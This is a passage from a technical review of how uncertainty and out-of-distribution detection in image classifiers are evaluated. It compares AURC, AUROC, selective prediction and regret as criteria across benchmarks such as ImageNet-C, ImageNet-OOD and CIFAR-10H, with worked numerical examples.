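For failure detection, a system should accept a blurred image of a dog if the classifier labels it "dog" and reject it if the label is "cat". Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that this is the stated goal of most papers on OOD detection. The papers begin by citing the risk that classifiers can fail silently on unfamiliar inputs, but then test whether a detector can predict an "outlier" label that does not depend on the classifier's answers.

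They think that label is subjective for covariate shift, because nobody can say how much blur turns an image into an outlier. They also object that a detector scores higher on the usual test for accepting clean images that the classifier gets wrong. They don't object to the label where there is no classifier, as in a search for anomalies in unlabeled data.

Their preferred metric is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which averages the error rate over all rejection rates, just as Mucsányi and colleagues averaged accuracy. Lower values are better. Suppose the classifier's answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting them one at a time gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If the wrong answer were last, the AURC would be 0.063.

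AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. The AUROC for failure detection measures only the ranking, which can make comparisons unfair when a method changes the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse could raise its own AUROC by adding many mistakes that are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class. ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout had made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC on both datasets.

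The researchers compared methods from several fields on six image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions. Overall, no method beat the largest predicted probability, whether taken from a single run or averaged over dropout runs. The table compares the largest probability from a single run with the Mahalanobis score, both using a vision transformer.

| Test | Largest probability | Mahalanobis |
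|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10 with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.208 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |

These are AURCs, where lower is better, so the largest probability did better on corrupted images and Mahalanobis did better on new classes. Every accepted image from a new class counts as an error, which makes failure detection similar to OOD detection for new classes, but the two tasks differ for corrupted images. Mucsányi and colleagues found the same split for Mahalanobis on ImageNet.

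Numerical precision can affect such a comparison, because very high probabilities can round to exactly 1 and become tied. On a dataset built from ImageNet photographs, this happened to 53% of the transformer's predictions at the standard 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the failure AUROC of the largest probability from 0.889 to 0.944. Part of the advantage that some papers report over this baseline could therefore be due to rounding.

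New classes and mistakes can also occur together. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, assign a cost to each image that the system accepts:

| Accepted image | Cost |
|---|---|
| Known class, correct answer | 0 |
| Known class, wrong answer | β |
| New class | 1 − β |

The user chooses β, a number between 0 and 1, and the aim is to keep the average loss on accepted images low. The paper counts only new classes as outliers, so it doesn't test corrupted images. If the same losses are applied to a corrupted image of a known class, accepting it adds no loss when the image is classified correctly.

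Their analysis also explains how better OOD detection can make a system worse. A detector can separate familiar images from new classes more clearly by giving higher uncertainty to the new classes, or by giving lower uncertainty to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Lowering the uncertainty of these misclassified images raises the AUROC for OOD detection, but the system then accepts more mistakes.

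They found this effect with the *energy* score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. With a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, energy detected photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist better than the largest probability did. But it was no better at separating these photographs from correctly classified images. Energy improved detection only because it scored misclassified images as more familiar than the largest probability did.

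To avoid this, Xia and Bouganis keep the largest probability p and adjust it only when the features are unusual. If s measures how familiar the features are, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on familiar images, one version of the uncertainty score is

(1 − p) × (1 + exp(−(s − μ + 3σ) / σ))

For p = 0.9, the score is 0.105 when the features are average, 0.2 when they are three standard deviations less familiar than average, and about 2.1 at six. Most images with familiar features therefore keep nearly the same ranking as before, while an image with very unfamiliar features can be rejected even if the classifier is confident. On ImageNet-scale tests, this method consistently matched or beat scoring by the largest probability. It might still reject a correctly classified image if corruption makes the features unfamiliar enough.

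Xia and Bouganis note that a user with this goal doesn't need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because both can lead to answers worth rejecting. Not separating them is a drawback when testing epistemic uncertainty, though, because ambiguous images also cause mistakes.

Another weakness of failure detection is that it counts accepting a badly damaged image as the right decision if the network guesses the class correctly from the background, even when the object is unrecognizable.

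### Scoring the answers that remain

A simple way to evaluate rejection is to check how accurate the system is on the images it accepts. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, did this on ImageNet-C. Their uncertainty score is the *Bregman Information*, a generalization of variance that measures how much an ensemble's logits vary. For members with logits z₁, …, z_M and average logits z̄,

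B = [LSE(z₁) + … + LSE(z_M)] / M − LSE(z̄)

where LSE is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, as in the energy score. If two members both have the logits (2, 0), B is zero. If one has (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), each LSE is 2.127, the LSE of the average (1, 1) is 1.693, and B is 0.434.

The formula comes from splitting the expected log loss into label noise, the bias of the average prediction, and the Bregman Information, which is how much predictions vary from one trained model to another. More training data can reduce that variation, so the score is conceptually similar to mutual information. The score can be computed directly from the logits, without converting them to probabilities.

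Their system used the usual threshold rule, with the threshold set at a quantile of B on the clean validation images. A single ResNet-50 made all the predictions and the ensemble supplied only the uncertainty, so the ensemble's usually higher accuracy did not affect the comparison. The baseline applied the same rule to the network's largest probability.

With strict thresholds, accuracy on accepted images depended much less on the type and severity of corruption when the system used Bregman Information than when it used the largest class probability. With the largest class probability, accuracy fell as severity rose. In one experiment, the researchers chose thresholds so that accuracy on accepted, severely corrupted images would match the network's accuracy on clean validation images. These thresholds rejected about 7% of clean images with Bregman Information and about 14% with the largest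 class probability.

This result is more meaningful to a user than an AUROC because it gives both a target and what must be given up to reach it. Their procedure labels rejected images "OOD", but it is closer to failure detection, since a corrupted image does no harm if the model classifies it correctly. They didn't compare the score with other leading methods, and they describe the experiments as preliminary.

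Accuracy on accepted images can be misleading on its own, because a system can reach 100% by accepting only one easy image. Suppose two systems are both 78% accurate on the severely corrupted images they accept, but one accepts 40% of them and the other 4%. The first is far more useful. A study that scores rejection this way should also report the share of corrupted images the system accepts at each severity.

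### Keeping corrupted images and new classes apart

Researchers can also use ImageNet-C without asking a model to reject anything. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test accuracy and calibration, and tests rejection on the unseen classes of ImageNet-O.

An *epinet* is a small network attached to a large, already trained one. Its inputs include the image, the large network's features and a random vector z. Each z gives a slightly different prediction, so drawing many of them works like an ensemble that takes little compute. Lu and colleagues averaged over 1,000 draws.

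On ImageNet-C, the epinet had about the same mean corruption error as the ResNet it was attached to, and slightly better calibration. Ordinary ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s did not do well, and their calibration on corrupted images got worse as the ensembles grew.

The epinet's main advantage was in *joint log loss*, which tests predictions for ten images at a time. Suppose there are two images that both show a dog. For half of the values of z, the network is certain that both are dogs, and for the other half, it is certain that both are cats. For either image alone, the probability of "dog" is 0.5. The probability that both are dogs is

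½ × (1 × 1) + ½ × (0 × 0) = ½

A network that independently gives each image a 0.5 probability of "dog" would give the pair of labels a probability of ¼. Its log loss is 1.386, compared with 0.693 for the first network. The first network does better because its uncertainty about the two images is linked, so learning one label would settle the other. Uncertainty that more data can resolve is epistemic, so joint log loss can test epistemic uncertainty on corrupted images without treating them as outliers. The epinet did far better on this metric than the ResNets and the ensembles.

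None of the models did well at rejecting ImageNet-O images. The epinet had the highest AUPR, but its score was not much above chance. The ResNets and ensembles were, on average, more confident about these unknown objects than about ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same models' confidence was reasonable on ImageNet-C, so testing only on corrupted images would not have revealed the problem.

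## Whether detecting corruption shows that a model knows its limits

Researchers who treat a high AUROC on corrupted images as evidence of good epistemic uncertainty assume that the uncertainty scores rise because the network has learned less about those images. But the scores could also respond directly to sharpness or contrast, regardless of what the network has learned. They could also rise because blur has hidden the object, in which case more training wouldn't help.

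### Corrupted images against new classes

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to find out whether detectors respond to new classes or to changes in how images look. Many collections of new classes differ from ImageNet in both ways because their photographs come from different sources. The 31,807 photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes, so the familiar and unfamiliar images went through the same collection process.

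To make sure the classes were new, the researchers removed the 1,000 familiar classes and every category broader or narrower than one of them. They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's category tree is unreliable for them. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore". Then they checked the remaining classes by hand and dropped those that people can't tell from a familiar class in a photograph, such as violas, which look like violins. This left 637 classes.

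They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and the table shows five of the detectors. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. The nearest-neighbor score is the distance from an image's features to the closest training features. The first two columns of numbers give AUROCs with the new classes as outliers and either clean or ImageNet-C images as inliers. The last two give the share of correctly classified images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of the new-class images.

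| Score | New classes vs. clean | New classes vs. corrupted | Correct clean images rejected | Correct corrupted images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 18% | 54% |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 19% | 67% |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 22% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 59% | 92% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.593 | 0.397 | 58% | 92% |

With corrupted images as the inliers, most of these scores did no better than guessing, and three did worse. ViM usually gave a corrupted photograph of a known class a higher uncertainty than a clean photograph of a class the network had never trained on. At the 75% threshold, it also rejected 85% of the corrupted images that the network had classified correctly. If these scores measured what the network had failed to learn, one would expect the new classes to get the higher uncertainty. The figures cover a mixture of corruptions,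 though, so they don't show how far this holds for blur alone.

Giving corrupted images the higher score might be justified if they were less like the training data than images of new classes typically are. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, sculptures and so on. They used a network trained on a separate dataset to measure each image's distance from its closest ImageNet photograph, then sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by that distance. At equal distances, three recent detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) were still better at detecting ImageNet-R. For energy, the fitted AUROC at a distance of zero was between 0.85 and 0.87 on ImageNet-R and between 0.76 and 0.78 on the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. For the largest probability, the difference between the two datasets was not statistically significant.

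They also give one photograph as an example. A ResNet-50 correctly classified an ostrich with a probability of almost 1, and every detector they tried rated the image more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still classified it correctly with a probability of 0.98, higher than for 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy detector now rated it more familiar than only 83.7% of those images, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. A single example proves little, but it shows how a harmless change to an image can shift a detector's score while the prediction stays the same.

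### Detecting blur without any training

Yang and colleagues then ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. No image is more familiar than any other to such a network, so a score that measures familiarity should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5 on the new classes, but it was above 0.5 on the strongest ImageNet-C blur and below 0.5 on the strongest noise. The detectors therefore rated blurred images as less familiar than clean ones and noisy images as more familiar. Untrained networks of two other designs showed the same bias, except with ViM on one of them.

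None of this can come from learned knowledge, because random weights contain no information about any image. The difference must come from the pixels and how the layers process them. One possible explanation is that blur and noise change the size of the values passing through the network. Each value in the first layer is a weighted sum of pixel values, and when the weights are random, its typical size grows with the sum of the squared pixel values. For example, if two neighboring pixels have values 0 and 2, their squares add up to 4. Blurring them to 1 and 1 lowers the sum to 2, while adding noise with a variance of 1 to each pixel raises it to 6 on average. Blur should therefore shrink the values in the network and flatten the final probabilities, and noise should do the opposite. This matches the direction of the bias for scores based on the logits.

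Training changes how a network responds to corruption. Krishnan and Tickoo's trained ResNet-50 detected Gaussian noise well, whereas the untrained networks ranked noisy and clean images in the wrong order. The check on untrained networks can't show how much of a trained network's AUROC on blur is due to learning, but it does show that a detector can score above 0.5 on blur without any learning. Anyone who reports a blur result could also report the untrained network's AUROC, which takes little compute because it requires no training.

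All seven detectors use a single network, so the check doesn't cover disagreement between ensemble members. The bias in that disagreement may well be in the opposite direction. If blur flattens the predictions of random networks, it also makes those predictions more alike, and mutual information would then be lower for blurred images than for clean ones.

### When blur hides the answer

Even if a network's reaction to blur depends on its training, the resulting uncertainty may not be epistemic. If a photograph shows one of two equally common dog breeds and strong blur hides which one, the true label probabilities change from (1, 0) or (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from zero to 0.693 nats.

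The same holds for corruption in general. Let Y be the class, X the clean image and c(X) its corrupted copy. The algorithm makes the copy from the clean image without looking at the label, so the copy can't contain more information about the class than the original did:

H(Y | c(X)) ≥ H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains in the class after someone sees the image. Corruption can therefore never lower the average aleatoric uncertainty. Mild blur may leave it almost unchanged, since people can still recognize the object. Corruption at severity 5 could increase it greatly.

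An ideal network would give the true probabilities for every image, clean or blurred. It would have nothing left to learn, so a correct epistemic score would be zero for all images and have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The entropy of the network's predictions would still be higher for many of the blurred images, so entropy could get a high AUROC even though it is entirely aleatoric here. A reader who took the corruption test as a measure of epistemic uncertainty would then wrongly prefer entropy to the correct epistemic score.

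A researcher could separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training a second network on both clean and blurred images. The uncertainty that disappears was epistemic for the first network, and the rest is mostly aleatoric, though some may come from the second network's own limits. In the published corruption tests, an AUROC alone reflects both kinds.

### How dataset curation helps aleatoric scores

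Mucsányi and colleagues found that aleatoric scores nearly always detected corrupted ImageNet images better than epistemic ones did. Even if aleatoric uncertainty is just ambiguity, which familiar images can have too, it can help distinguish corrupted images from the originals because people who build datasets try to remove ambiguous images. ImageNet's makers showed candidate photographs to several people and kept those on which enough of them agreed, which removed most photographs without a clear label.

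To see how strong this filter's effect can be, suppose three people label each photograph independently, and the dataset includes only the photographs that all three label the same way.

| Chance of each label | Chance that all three agree |
|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ten labels at 0.1 each | 0.01 |

Such a filter leaves few very ambiguous photographs among the familiar images. An image with a high aleatoric score would therefore probably not have made it into the dataset, which is a good reason to suspect that it is an outlier. This inference requires no estimate of what the network has learned.

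An aleatoric score should therefore miss images that are unlike the training data but still have an obvious label, such as a brightened photograph of a dog. Krishnan and Tickoo's network, scored by total entropy, detected brightness much less well than defocus blur. That fits the explanation, although brightness also does less damage to images in general. The filter is imperfect too, since ImageNet's own validation set contains ambiguous photographs.

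### Good detection by a poor classifier

A system can detect corrupted images well but still handle them poorly. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, combined three evidential networks into a system called CDEC. Its epistemic score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among all weighted averages of the three networks' predictions. They trained CDEC on clean handwritten digits from MNIST and compared it with a group of three Bayesian networks. To test both systems on corrupted images, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

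| System | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on noisy digits |
|---|---|---|
| CDEC | 98.11% | 47.92% |
| Bayesian networks | 97.50% | 90.30% |

CDEC's uncertainty scores still separated noisy digits from clean ones well. The Bayesian networks classified nine out of ten noisy digits correctly, so the digits were still readable, and most of CDEC's errors were due to CDEC itself rather than to information lost in the noise.

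The high uncertainty was appropriate in one way, because a system that is about to get half its answers wrong should be uncertain. But a corruption test doesn't reward the Bayesian networks for continuing to work, and might even penalize them for it. The test also doesn't show which noisy digits CDEC got wrong, and Caprio and colleagues explicitly distinguish identifying those errors from detecting the noise.

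Postels and colleagues argue more generally that outlier detection can be solved without reference to the classifier. For example, a program that measures how sharply neighboring pixels differ, as some cameras do to focus, could separate strongly blurred photographs from clean ones without recognizing any objects. Its AUROC would be high, but it would not measure any network's uncertainty.

Paplhám and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. Let p_in(x) be the probability density of an image x among the inliers and p_out(x) its density among the outliers. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for telling the groups apart is the ratio

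s(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

An image's likelihood ratio is its probability among the outliers divided by its probability among the inliers. At any given false alarm rate, no other score detects more outliers, so none can have a higher AUROC. The ratio depends only on the two sets of images, not on the labels, the network's predictions or the loss. If a blurred picture is twenty times as likely among the outliers as among the inliers, its ratio is 20 whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Training a network on more data lowers its epistemic uncertainty but doesn't change the ratio.

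### Regret as the criterion

Paplhám and colleagues therefore evaluate epistemic scores by how well they identify regret, the model's expected loss on an image minus that of the best possible predictor. Under log loss, if p holds the true class probabilities and q the model's, the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q:

regret(x) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K)

For an ideal Bayesian learner, which averages over all plausible models with the right weights, mutual information equals the learner's expected regret. An ensemble's mutual information only approximates that value.

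Two images illustrate how regret differs from ordinary uncertainty. For the first, the true probabilities are split evenly between cat and dog, and the model predicts that split. Its expected loss is 0.69 nats, but its regret is zero. The second is certainly a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Its expected loss is lower, at 0.60 nats, but all of it is regret. A system should therefore reject the first image first if the goal is to avoid errors, but the second if the goal is to avoid regret. A badly blurred photograph that the model handles as well as anyone could has zero regret, like the first image.

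The researchers also fitted a model to 50 points from a small artificial problem. The true curve oscillates rapidly in one region, training points are scarce in another, and the data are very noisy in a third. Because they knew everything about the problem, they could work out which 20% of the inputs the best score for each task would select. The sets for outlier detection and regret overlapped by at most 0.35, measured as the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. So even perfect scores for the two tasks pick out largely different inputs.

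### Tests with repeated human labels

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing fourteen methods on image collections with several human labels per image, treating the distribution of labels as the true probabilities. The collections were CIFAR-10H; DCIC, a group of eight specialized datasets on subjects such as plankton and trees; and APPA-REAL, which records the apparent ages of people in photographs. They accepted images in order of epistemic score, from least to most uncertain, and averaged the regret over all acceptance rates. They then rescaled this average so that 0 corresponds to the best possible order and 1 to a random order.

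They also ranked the methods by their performance on three common tasks. The table shows how strongly each ranking correlates with the ranking by regret. The DCIC figures are medians over the five datasets on which the regret ranking was stable.

| Task | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, similar outliers | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, very different outliers | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
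| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, knowing which method detects outliers best is almost no help in predicting which one identifies regret best. The last row shows that chance variation between training runs can't explain this. Individual methods rank very differently on the two tasks. The next table gives CIFAR-10H results for six of the fourteen methods, with ranks in parentheses and similar-looking CIFAR-100 images as the outliers. SWAG averages over weights collected as training continues, SNGP replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, and NatPN is an evidential method that uses the density of the features.

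| Method | OOD detection, AUROC | Regret, 0 is best |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.370 (3) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

Someone choosing by AUROC would take the deep ensemble and pass over SWAG, while someone choosing by regret would do the reverse.

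The evidential network was the best at ordering its regret, but its average regret without the rescaling was by far the highest of the fourteen, at 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. The results also depend on the choice of loss. Under the Brier loss, the evidential network fell from first place to thirteenth, and rankings by regret under two different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44. Regret is a more direct criterion than outlier detection, but a researcher still has to decide which kind of error counts.

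In the same data, the *true* aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. The strong correlation between aleatoric and epistemic scores may therefore be partly correct, at least on that dataset, although Mucsányi and colleagues blamed it mostly on the entropy decomposition.

None of the outliers in these experiments were corrupted copies, so the correlations don't carry over directly to ImageNet-C. Measuring regret on that benchmark would require several people to label each corrupted image. The labels of the clean originals wouldn't work, because blur changes what people can see.

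Selective prediction needs only one label per image, and it agrees closely with regret, so it looks like a good substitute. Paplhám and colleagues warn that this agreement depends on the data. On most of their datasets, the images with the highest expected loss also have the highest regret. When they trained the networks on the full spread of human labels, more of the remaining loss was aleatoric, and on one of the tree datasets the correlation between the two rankings dropped to 0.25. Strong blur could have a similar effect, since it adds loss that no model can avoid.

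### The case for keeping outlier detection

The usual test can still be defended on the grounds that a low AUROC is a useful warning of a bad score, even though a high one proves little. Experiments by Paplhám and colleagues offer some support for this view. NatPN ranked outliers the wrong way round, and it was also the only one of the fourteen methods that ordered the regret worse than random. On APPA-REAL, the rankings by outlier detection and by regret agreed moderately well.

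The warning is more convincing for new classes than for blur, since a network can be rightly certain about a blurred dog.

The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the regret paper, keeps outlier detection but leaves out corrupted images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the harder outliers are images of new classes from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the easier ones are nature photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of surfaces from the Textures dataset. The benchmark uses each method's epistemic score to detect the outliers and reports the mean AUROC over three runs.

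On the easier outliers, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat a single ordinary network, while evidential networks were among the worst. When Hofman and colleagues ran selective prediction on ImageNet, using total uncertainty as the score, the single network was highly competitive. They argue that the right metric depends on what the uncertainty is for, and they don't look for one overall winner. Some of their other tests use datasets with repeated human labels, which let them compare predictions with the spread of those labels without a stand-in task.

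Testing with new classes instead of blurred images avoids the problem that corruption hides the answer, but a detector can still score well by reacting to appearance. Yang and colleagues point out that iNaturalist and Textures each come from a very narrow domain. They also found that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, and that ASH-B, another recent detector, tends to flag images that look like text. On OpenImage-O, whose new classes come from a different source than ImageNet, ViM's AUROC was 0.043 higher than the largest probability's, and ASH-B's was 0.055 higher. On ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes come from the same source as the familiar ones, ViM's advantage disappeared and ASH-B did slightly worse than the largest probability.
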